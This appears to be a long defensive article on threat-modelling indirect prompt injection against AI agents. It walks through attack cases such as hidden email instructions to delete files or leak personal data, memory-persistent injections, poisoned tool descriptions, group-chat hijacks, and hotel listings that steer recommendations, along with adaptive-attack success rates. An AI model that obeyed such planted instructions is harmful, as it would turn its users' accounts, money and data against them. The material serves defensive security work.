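# Threat-modelling indirect prompt injection by what an attacker could make an agent do

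## What indirect prompt injection is and what the method asks

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. The attacker writes instructions into something the software will read while it works for somebody else, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. The attack can do the most damage through AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and can call tools. Tools are functions that send an email, open a web address, run a command or pay an invoice, for example. An agent that follows the attacker's instructions does so with its user's accounts and permissions.

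Security teams can prepare for this by threat modelling, which means working out how a system could come to harm, ideally while its design can still be changed. In one method for agents, the analyst takes each input that an attacker could write to, assumes the agent will obey any instructions it finds there, and identifies the worst that could follow, such as private data sent to a stranger, money moved, or systems changed. The analyst then ranks these outcomes, checks them against existing safeguards, and lists any that no safeguard covers as things to fix.

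Attackers already use indirect prompt injection outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### How a sentence in an email becomes an action

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to other parts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, lists these parts as external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. At each turn, the surrounding program gives the model its context, which is all the text (and any images) the model works from to produce its next output. The context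 contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and a record of what has happened so far. The model then produces either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, ordinary code carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. Because each result can change the next step, nobody can map in advance the path an agent will take for a given request, as NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* pointed out in October 2025.

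Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail. The model requests the mail tool, and the code fetches the messages and adds their full text to the context. One message is from a stranger. In UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, this email looks like a missed-delivery notice but also contains an instruction for AI assistants to delete the user's files, formatted so that a mail program doesn't display it. The user's request and the stranger's instruction are now in the same context, as the same kind of tokens, the word fragments on which a model works. On its next turn, the model may request a delete command instead of writing the summary, and the tool call doesn't record whose instruction it followed. This can happen without the attacker logging in to anything or the user making a mistake.

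Real attempts are often less blunt. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email posed as a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Among routine action items, it told the reader's assistant that it was fully authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". It worked in half of OpenAI's tests when the user made one particular request. OpenAI concluded that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the confidence tricks that criminals play on human staff, and that a filter that looks for suspicious phrases will usually miss them.

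All of this is *indirect* injection. In *direct* injection, the attacker is the user, who types the manipulative text, typically to get a model to write something its makers trained it to refuse. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, from February 2025, rates direct injection as the lesser problem because it normally affects only the attacker's own session, whereas indirect injection puts the attacker's text into someone else's. The exception is when the agent has wider permissions than the person using it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical case of an insider who lacks permission to delete firewall logs, but asks a software-patching agent that has it to install an update and clean up the logs.

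Greshake, Endres and colleagues published the first systematic account of the indirect attack, *Not what you've signed up for*, in February 2023. They built a chat application with mock tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, consulting an address book and keeping notes, and fed it poisoned content. In one demonstration, the assistant read a malicious email, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them, where other people's assistants could pick it up. In another, the model saved part of the attacker's instructions to its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation, which brought it back under the attacker's influence. The researchers also manipulated Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, and found that its filters blocked text typed by a user but let the same text through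 when the assistant read it on a page. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, was harder to manipulate because the injection depended heavily on the surrounding code and lost much of its effect inside larger programs.

These were demonstrations, mostly with prepared content and with the model's randomness turned off, so they show what an attacker can do but provide little evidence of how often it would work. Their lasting contribution is a classification of attacks by what the attacker gains (stolen information, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated answers, loss of service) rather than by the trick that gets the text past the model. Greshake and colleagues wanted a scheme that would still hold when the tricks changed. Threat modelling by worst consequence also starts from what an attack could achieve.

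### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for the underlying problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, October 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

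No line of the compiler's code was wrong. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and Hardy concluded that it had no way to keep them apart. It was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler declare which authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A customer could then give the compiler only a file they already had the right to write.

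An agent is in the same position as the compiler, but it can access more valuable files. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can use the agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took those actions.

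Hardy's deputy could be fixed, and in December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post on whether an agent can be, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, disputes the comparison many security professionals make between the two attacks. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types a fragment of SQL into, say, a field on a web page, and the database executes it as a command. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the data as an instruction, whatever the data contain.

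A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and David C argues that people distinguish "data" from "instructions" in that text but the model does not. In the post's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line asking for approval. Developers can try to detect such lines, train the model to prioritise the real instructions, or mark the CV as data. Each of these makes the attack harder, but each adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as developers fixed SQL injection, and advises organisations to reduce its likelihood and impact. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

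That argument is about guarantees, and it is compatible with models that resist most attacks. OpenAI reports that most of the attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses, and it expects a sufficiently intelligent model to withstand social engineering better than a person would. Yet OpenAI too designs its products assuming that some attempts will succeed. In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes often on the subject, quotes Google's security engineers as similarly conceding that current models do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt, and that every further turn of the loop is another opportunity for a hijack. Willison still faulted them for inviting developers to ask whether their agent can clearly tell trusted input from untrusted, since the only correct answer is that it cannot.

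### The five steps

If nobody can promise that the model will refuse, a team needs to know what happens when it does not. Threat modelling is a way to find out. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, reduces it to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it has done all this well enough. Teams can answer the second question in many ways, including with STRIDE, a checklist of threat types. With the method, a team answers all four questions in five steps for an agent exposed to indirect injection.

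1. List every input that reaches the agent's context, and mark those that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered.
2. For each marked input, assume that the agent does whatever the attacker wants, and trace the worst consequences that its tools and permissions allow.
3. Rank the consequences.
4. Compare each one with the existing controls, the safeguards that would prevent, limit, detect or reverse it, and note where none would hold with an attacker steering the model.
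5. Test the result on the real system, because the list of inputs may be incomplete and a control may not work as its designers believe.

In the talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler (2025), a technical director at the security consultancy NCC Group, imagines an application whose model can buy products, delete the user's account, add friends and look up the weather. The user asks for the weather, and the weather service returns a sunny forecast along with an instruction to buy a hundred copies of a book.

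The first step puts the weather service's reply on the list, though few developers would think of a forecast as a route for an attack. The second step depends only on the agent's tools, which here let whoever writes the forecast spend the user's money or delete the account. If the shop accepts returns but cannot restore an account, the deletion ranks higher. Suppose the shop's own code requires the user's confirmation before a purchase but not before a deletion. The deletion is then a control gap, meaning a reachable consequence that no control limits. The team can test this finding by putting a harmless instruction into a mock forecast and watching what the application does. Nothing before that test requires a judgment about how readily the model follows injected instructions, so the analysis can start before there is a model to try.

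### Where the method comes from

Several security teams arrived at the method's central assumption within about two years, and each stated a different part of it. Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, called the idea "models as threat actors". An attacker who can steer a model can reach each interface behind it "as if it were directly available", so designers should deny the model anything they would deny the attacker. The following year's talk turned this into an exercise in which designers replace every model with a hostile person and see how the threat model changes. Brauchler refined the exercise by replacing a model only where it receives untrusted data. The five steps follow the refined version because otherwise an agent that reads only what its owner types would look as dangerous as one that reads the open web.

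At the same conference, Black Hat USA in August 2025, Lynch and Harang (2025) of NVIDIA's AI red team presented *From Prompts to Pwns*. Their team attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. They described what they called the universal antipattern, an antipattern being a common design that reliably causes trouble. In this one, untrusted input enters a system, something open to manipulation, such as a language model, processes it, and the result goes to a tool that acts. For the first stage, the analyst asks which input sources an attacker can control; for the second, what lies downstream and where it is weak; and for the third, which tools the system invokes after the processing and where they run. Lynch and Harang also changed an old maxim of network defence, "assume breach", to "assume prompt injection".

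Their questions help an analyst trace the path of an attack but not judge how bad the outcome could be. For a system that calls tools based on a model's output, David C's NCSC post equates the impact of an injection with the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. By August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC's interim advice was to threat-model an agent's prompts, tools, networks and accessible services and use the results to decide which additional controls the agent needs.

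The direct-access rule is close to a literal description for an agent that can open web addresses, though it can look too harsh. Someone who plants a paragraph in an email gets one attempt and cannot see the outcome, while someone with real access can look around and adapt. Greshake and colleagues narrowed that difference in 2023 by getting their mock assistant to fetch new commands from an attacker's server each time the user made a request.

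The method also understates the risk in another respect, because it counts only tools. A hijacked assistant with no sensitive tools can still give its user a false summary or recommend a fraudulent website, and the user may act on it. NVIDIA regards such misinformation as the main remaining risk for this kind of agent, and Lynch and Harang advise developers to accept it, using citations and user education to reduce it. That may be adequate for a shopping assistant, but where people rely on the summary to make medical or legal decisions, the threat model should include the consequences of a false answer as well as those of tool misuse.

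## Why the method assumes that the injection succeeds

The method assumes that the agent will obey an injection because no filter or training stops every one, an attacker can try many times with little effort, and one success may be enough. Even if an agent ignores crude injections, as current models can, it will eventually act on some of the hostile text it reads if it reads enough. The damage will then depend on what the agent is able to do.

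Assuming that the injection succeeds is justified only if failures are frequent or harmful enough to matter. It is not enough that no defence stops every injection, because that would also be true of a defence that failed once in a billion attempts, and few people would redesign a product because of it. The argument therefore depends on how often good defences fail against a determined attacker and how many attempts that attacker gets.

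### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve recent defences, most of whose designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team of fourteen included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They criticised some designers for testing with a fixed list of known attack texts, and others for running a generic attack program with little computing power. A real attacker looks at the defence and keeps changing the text until something works.

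The researchers built their attacks around a loop in which the attacker drafts candidate texts, runs them against the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best texts to write the next batch. One version used a genetic algorithm, with a language model rewriting the promising candidates. Another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. A third used the target model's internal gradients, and the fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to succeed.

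Two of the twelve defences mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. The other ten address prompt injection, and they work in four ways:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. The search attack exceeded 95% against both.
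- **Training.** MetaSecAlign trains the model on examples of injections. Its designers reported a 2% success rate for attackers, and the search attack reached 96%. StruQ, which takes a similar approach, failed in every case the researchers tried.
- **Filtering.** A separate detector reads the text and flags injections. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.
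- **Secret checks.** MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the injected text. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about this check, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked. Data Sentinel, which tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key, also failed every time.

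The search attack succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of the scenarios, while the human participants collectively broke every scenario in that subset.

These percentages describe what a determined attacker can find, not how many ordinary attempts would work. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, against the detectors, showed them the detector's confidence score after each draft. A stranger sending an email gets no such feedback. The tests also differed between defences, so the numbers can't be used to rank them. The researchers still recommend detectors as one layer, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. But the results undermine the habit of treating a near-zero rate on a fixed test as evidence of safety.

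### Why filters struggle with a plausible request

Early injections could be as simple as a direct instruction added to a Wikipedia article. OpenAI argues that attackers moved on to social engineering as models learned to ignore such commands. The restructuring email from the previous section shows why this works. The user had asked the agent to research the day's emails in depth and to check every source that might supply information about a new employee process. The email offered such a source, so following it looked like part of the task.

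A filter that reads this email has to decide whether its claims are true, including whether the company has a compliance validation system and whether anybody has authorised the assistant to send that system names and addresses. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, one text that got past a detector posed as a company policy on recording calendar changes, but the supposed record-keeping was deleting a file. Some company might have such a policy, so a detector strict enough to catch the text would also block a good deal of legitimate mail.

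Suppose one message in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 99% of injections while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary messages. Out of a million messages, it would catch 99 of the 100 injections and flag about 10,000 ordinary ones. Staff reviewing a hundred false alarms for each real attack would soon ask for a looser setting. The 99% catch rate is also optimistic, since an attacker who can test messages against the filter will send the kind it misses.

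OpenAI treats the agent like a customer service employee who can issue refunds. The employer trains staff to recognise dishonest customers but expects some staff to be fooled, so its software limits how much each customer can get back, however convincing their story is.

### What current models withstand

The defended models in the 2025 study were older than today's, and newer ones do far better against existing attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from Gray Swan, a firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models, covering 37 scenarios with irreversible harms such as leaked data or unintended payments. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with fifteen. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust of the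 other companies' models, with a 9.2% attack success rate within fifteen attempts. Most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

Those attacks were a fixed set, however, and Anthropic warns that fixed tests can create false confidence, so it also used Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to write better attacks. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic first ran an existing version and then a stronger one, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the results with the models' extended reasoning on and Anthropic's special injection safeguards off.

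| Model | Earlier Shade: successful attempts | Earlier Shade: scenarios broken | Stronger Shade: successful attempts | Stronger Shade: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

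Only the attacker changed between the two halves of the table. The stronger attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 36 scenarios, and Opus 5 became the most vulnerable of the four models. A buyer who saw only the first half might have called Sonnet 5 nearly immune and preferred Opus 5 to Fable 5.1.

Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive because Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers usually do not know the target that well, and every extra attempt makes detection more likely. That is a fair objection to reading 57% as a forecast. The objection is weaker for a widely sold product, because an attacker can buy the same agent, imitate the victim's likely setup, and practise on it unobserved.

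The figure for Fable 5.1 also includes answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when Anthropic's classifiers suspect that a request concerns hacking. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. This is encouraging, but Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models, so Fable 5.1 has yet to face a version trained against it. Customers get the whole system, so a security team that looked up only the robustness of the model named in its contract would have missed the model that answered most of these requests.

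Anthropic then turned on its injection probes, which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. The share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 fell from 57% to 13%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. The attacker needed more attempts with the probes on, but could still succeed in almost every scenario by persisting.

Results in other settings were much better. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its graphical interface, Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts. In a web browser, attacks first developed against an older model succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts. None succeeded once Anthropic added the probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

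According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection attacks and 97.13% robust to indirect ones, which means failure rates of one in 10,000 and roughly one in 35. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in an earlier model. In *FrontierBreach*, the security vendor PromptArmor states that its own benchmark is the only known one to record a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses, and its claim implies that the other known benchmarks had found none in that model.

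### What repeated attempts add up to

A small success rate per attempt can become a large one over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within ten tries, 63% within 100, and over 99% within 500. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* called a 1% rate in Anthropic's testing a meaningful risk.

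Real attempts are not independent, and the formula usually overstates how quickly a fixed set of attacks will succeed. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Given the 4.7% rate for one attempt, the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

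The main reason is that targets differ in how vulnerable they are. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time against one deployment in ten and never works against the other nine. After 100 tries against each, the attacker will almost certainly have broken only the vulnerable one, or 10% of deployments. The formula gives 63%, because it applies the average success rate of 1% to every deployment. Any such variation between targets makes the true figure lower than the formula's. The earlier Shade test shows the same effect. At an average of 9.26% per attempt, 200 independent tries would break practically every scenario, but nine of the 40 were never broken.

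Attempts can also be near-copies of one another. Zorz (2026) warned in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same attack many times over. A team that tests its agent against 1,000 variants of one trick learns only how the agent handles that trick.

But an attacker who learns from each failure and adapts has a better chance on the next try, so *p* rises with repeated attempts. A rate measured with old attacks therefore underestimates the danger, as it did for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

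The risk also depends on whether the attacks succeed or fail together. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each copy has a 1% chance of working, an average of ten will succeed, whether or not the copies are independent. If they are independent, the number will usually be close to ten. If the agents all run the same model and respond identically, there is a 99% chance that no copy works and a 1% chance that all thousand do. The attacker is then less likely to succeed at all, but the worst case is a hundred times the average. Each user's risk is 1% in both cases, but the company that runs the agents has to plan for a mass compromise.

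Anyone who knows an agent's email address can choose how many attempts to make, and each extra message costs almost nothing. On the open web, the number of attempts depends on how many of the pages an agent visits contain planted instructions. The websites Zscaler found in 2026 show that attackers plant them, but a company can't use a handful of discoveries to estimate how many its agent will encounter in a year. An average for the whole web wouldn't help much either if an attacker has chosen a particular victim and knows which pages its agent reads.

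### Whether better models make the assumption too pessimistic

Models have quickly become better at resisting injection. SecurityWeek reported that one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. In 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If this continues, a team that still designs for a successful injection may be giving up features and annoying users with confirmation prompts to get protection it no longer needs.

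The low figures have not held up well, though. The same article gave Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% within fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the model's rate was 4.8%. The setup had also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole difference. On Anthropic's newer set of browser tests, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in seven of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them. A good result in one setting also doesn't necessarily carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, while in a graphical interface the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, that rate had risen to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

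Attackers also benefit from better models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that more capable language models wrote more effective injections against other models. However, the best automated method succeeded only about 5% of the time against GPT-5, and attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to it. An attacker therefore needs access to the target model or something close to it, which for a commercial model usually means opening an account. More training may not help defenders, as Zorz described research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), Google says that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

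Even if a model were safe enough, it would be hard to show this by testing. Suppose a company expects 10,000 hostile messages a year and will accept a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. By the formula, the success rate per message must be no more than about one in a million. To establish that with 95% confidence, testers would need around three million independent attempts with no successes. Shade made 8,000 attempts per model in the coding test and 2,800 in the graphical one. Tests of this size can expose a weak model, but they are too small to show that a model is safe enough to guard something whose loss its owner could not accept.

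The measured success rate still matters. An agent that can issue refunds of up to £20 and faces 1,000 hostile attempts a year would lose about £200 at a 1% success rate, probably less than the cost of having a person check every refund. At 50% it would lose £10,000, and the check might pay for itself. A low rate is therefore a good reason to omit the check here, provided that ordinary code enforces the refund limit and that the testers used adaptive attacks against the deployed system, including any fallback model.

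If the agent can read the personnel files and email anyone, a single successful injection could expose every employee, and the company cannot recall the data. Cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.1% would be a large improvement for a model developer, but over 1,000 independent attempts the attacker would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The company would do better to prevent the agent from sending those files to strangers.

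## Listing the inputs an attacker can write to

The first step of the method is to make an inventory of the agent's input channels, the routes by which text and images enter its context. For each channel, the analyst answers four questions:

1. Who can write to it? If anyone other than the user or operator can, the channel is untrusted.
2. What does writing cost them? A stranger who can write for free can try many times.
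3. Does the agent read it without the user asking? If so, the attack doesn't depend on the user making a mistake.
4. Does anything store the content, so that the agent reads it again later? If so, one injection can keep working for weeks and may reach other users.

The most reliable way to find input channels is to read the code that assembles the context, because all the text the model reads passes through it. An analyst who works from a list of product features will probably miss file names, error messages and tool descriptions. The table gives typical answers for an office or coding agent, but a product's settings can change any of them.

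| Channel | Who can write to it | Cost of writing | Read without the user asking? | Stored and read again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | Anyone who knows the address | Almost nothing | Often, during sorting or search | Yes, until someone deletes it |
| Web pages and search results | Anyone who can publish a page or a comment | Low, plus the effort of getting the agent to visit | Often, while it researches a task | On the site, and sometimes in a cache |
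| Shared files | Anyone with edit access, and the authors of any text they copied in | An upload or an invitation | Often, when a search retrieves them | Yes |
| Code repositories and issues | For a public project, anyone can open an issue, but a maintainer must accept code | A free account | Yes, in automated workflows | Yes |
| Tool results | Whoever supplied the data behind the tool | From a product review to a hacked database | Whenever the agent calls the tool | Sometimes |
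| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer | Getting someone to install the tool | Usually, in every session | Yes, and the developer may change them |
| Memory | The agent, and so anyone whose text it has read | One successful injection | Often, at the start of a session | Yes |
| Messages from other agents | The other agent, and so anyone who can write to its inputs | One successful injection of that agent | Yes | Sometimes |

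"Without the user asking" includes cases where the user asked for something else. Schneider's *Every Component Passed Review* describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated in June 2025. An email with invisible text sat unopened in an inbox until the user asked for a summary of recent mail. Copilot retrieved the email along with the others, followed the instructions in the invisible text, and put private information into the address of an image, which the user's browser then requested. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. Researchers have shown that calendar invitations can work the same way with Google's Gemini.

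A shared document also has to turn up in the agent's search results, but this may be easy to achieve. Schneider cites an experiment in which attacks on simple retrieval systems succeeded more than 90% of the time with only five documents planted among millions. The more elaborate search systems that companies tend to use reduce the effect but don't eliminate it.

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like part of the software. Many agents get them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. In Schneider's example, a tool that checks a project for outdated packages has a description telling the agent to hand over the project's secrets files, supposedly for a compliance audit. A developer could also publish a harmless description, wait for the customer to approve the tool, and change it a week later. The inventory should therefore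 record whether the system keeps using the approved version of the description.

### Trust belongs to the author

A company's support-ticket database is an internal system with logins and audit records, but strangers write much of its text. If the inventory lists the database as trusted because the company runs it, any customer can give the agent instructions. The analyst should ask who wrote each piece of text, whichever system holds it.

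Schneider describes a customer service department with four agents. The triage agent talks to customers, the knowledge agent looks up documents, the transaction agent changes accounts and moves money, and the supervisor agent keeps the audit log. A customer hides an instruction in a support ticket, and the triage agent passes it on with its own notes. The transaction agent trusts the triage agent's messages, so it makes an unauthorised change to an account. The supervisor agent logs the change as legitimate because every message followed the usual protocol. Schneider's rule is that a message from another agent should be trusted only as much as "the peer agent's worst input". Here, that means treating the triage agent's messages like a customer's.

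GitHub has built this principle into a product. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that hides items from an agent based on who wrote them. Code that a maintainer has merged ranks highest, followed by content from owners, members and collaborators, then from other contributors, then from unknown accounts. A workflow that edits code might accept only the top level, while one that sorts new issues has to read what strangers write. Maintainers can promote a single item after reading it, for example by adding a label. Meta has also proposed filtering by author.

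In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack that showed the danger of leaving a GitHub agentic workflow open to public issues. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a public issue steered an agent that could read private repositories and post public comments.

According to its reference page, GitHub rates everything in a private repository as approved, whoever wrote it, and applies no filter there by default. This is reasonable if only employees write in the repository. But if a script copies customers' bug reports into it, those reports get the same rating as an employee's text.

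### Success by channel in LivePI

An agent's software can also lose track of who wrote a message. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that can use its owner's email, chat accounts, files, browser and command line. They installed it on a cloud server with working test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance.

Their attacks arrived through seven channels: group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, an email, a to-do list on the server, a public code repository, and a programming tutorial on GitHub's text-sharing service, Gist. The attacker had one of five goals:

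- find wallet files and email the findings to an outsider
- turn off the firewall and automatic security updates
- download and run an untrusted script
- send an outsider a summary of the private inbox
- transfer cryptocurrency

Zhao and colleagues combined channels, goals and twelve attack techniques into 169 attacks and ran them with five models. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Channel | Attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
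|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| To-do list | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The group-chat attacks were the simplest. A member of the group told the agent what to do. Zhao and colleagues traced the attacks' success to the code that assembles the context. It labelled tool results separately but gave every group member's message the role "user", the same as the owner's requests, so the model had little information for telling a stranger from its owner.

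This is closer to an access-control error than to a model weakness, and choosing a better model didn't help. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate, but 15 of the 18 successful attacks on it came through group chats. Without those, its rate would have been about 2%. An analyst who checked who could write to the "user" role would have found the problem without running any attacks.

The other results depend on the task as well as the channel. In the to-do list tests, the user asked the agent to complete the items in order, which encouraged it to treat the file as instructions. The repository attacks hid harmful code in a package, and the code ran as soon as the agent imported it, so the model had no injected sentence to refuse. There were only four of these attacks, too few to estimate a rate. Zhao and colleagues also used fixed wordings, so the low rates for email and tutorials are weak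 evidence of how often an attacker who adapts would succeed.

They then reran the attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex with a text filter and coded rules for tool calls, and none succeeded. But they had written the rules with these attacks in mind, and they do not claim that the defence would work in general.

### Suppliers with an interest in the answer

Companies usually trust the services they connect to their agents. A hotel-booking service is unlikely to steal passwords, but the hotels listed on it want the agent to recommend them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what a provider such as a hotel could achieve by writing only in its own listing. The provider couldn't see the user's data, change the facts about any product or give the agent new permissions.

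The researchers built tasks in which a personal assistant helped a simulated user choose among three options. One option's listing contained hidden, general instructions to keep that option in focus, connect it to what the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. GPT-5 played the assistant, and six model setups, one of them also GPT-5, played the users. Compared with neutral text, the instructions raised the share of simulated users who chose that option from 9.5% to 86.9% in one assistant environment, from 15.9% to 62.8% in another, and from 27.0% to 60.6% in the third.

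Personalisation made the biggest difference. In the first environment, with GPT-5 in both roles, 11.8% of users chose the option when the listing was neutral. An instruction to promote the option raised the share to 43.8%, and adding an instruction to connect the option to the user's needs raised the share to 79.9%. The provider didn't have to know anything about the user, because the assistant looked up the details and made the argument itself.

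Wang and colleagues also ran 25 longer conversations in which a provider wanted something from the user, such as joining an event or taking on unpaid work. Full agreement rose from 8% to 24%, or from two users to six. All the users in the study were simulated, so we can't use the figures to predict how people would behave. The promoted option also always met the user's basic requirements, and it did less well against better alternatives. But the experiment shows that a provider with no special access can exploit what an assistant knows about its user.

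The inventory should record what each supplier is trusted to do. An agent may rely on a hotel for its room prices but have no reason to take the hotel's advice on how to compare hotels. A single "trusted" entry for the booking service would hide that difference.

### How distrust spreads

The inventory isn't finished when the analyst has marked the channels that outsiders can write to directly. Agents also write files, messages and database entries, and other agents read them. Security engineers handle this with trust labels, which are records attached to data that say how far to trust them. The usual rule, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) applies to agents, is that data derived from both trusted and untrusted data are untrusted. If 0 stands for trusted and 1 for untrusted, then data *z* derived from *x* and *y* have the label

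label(*z*) = max(label(*x*), label(*y*)).

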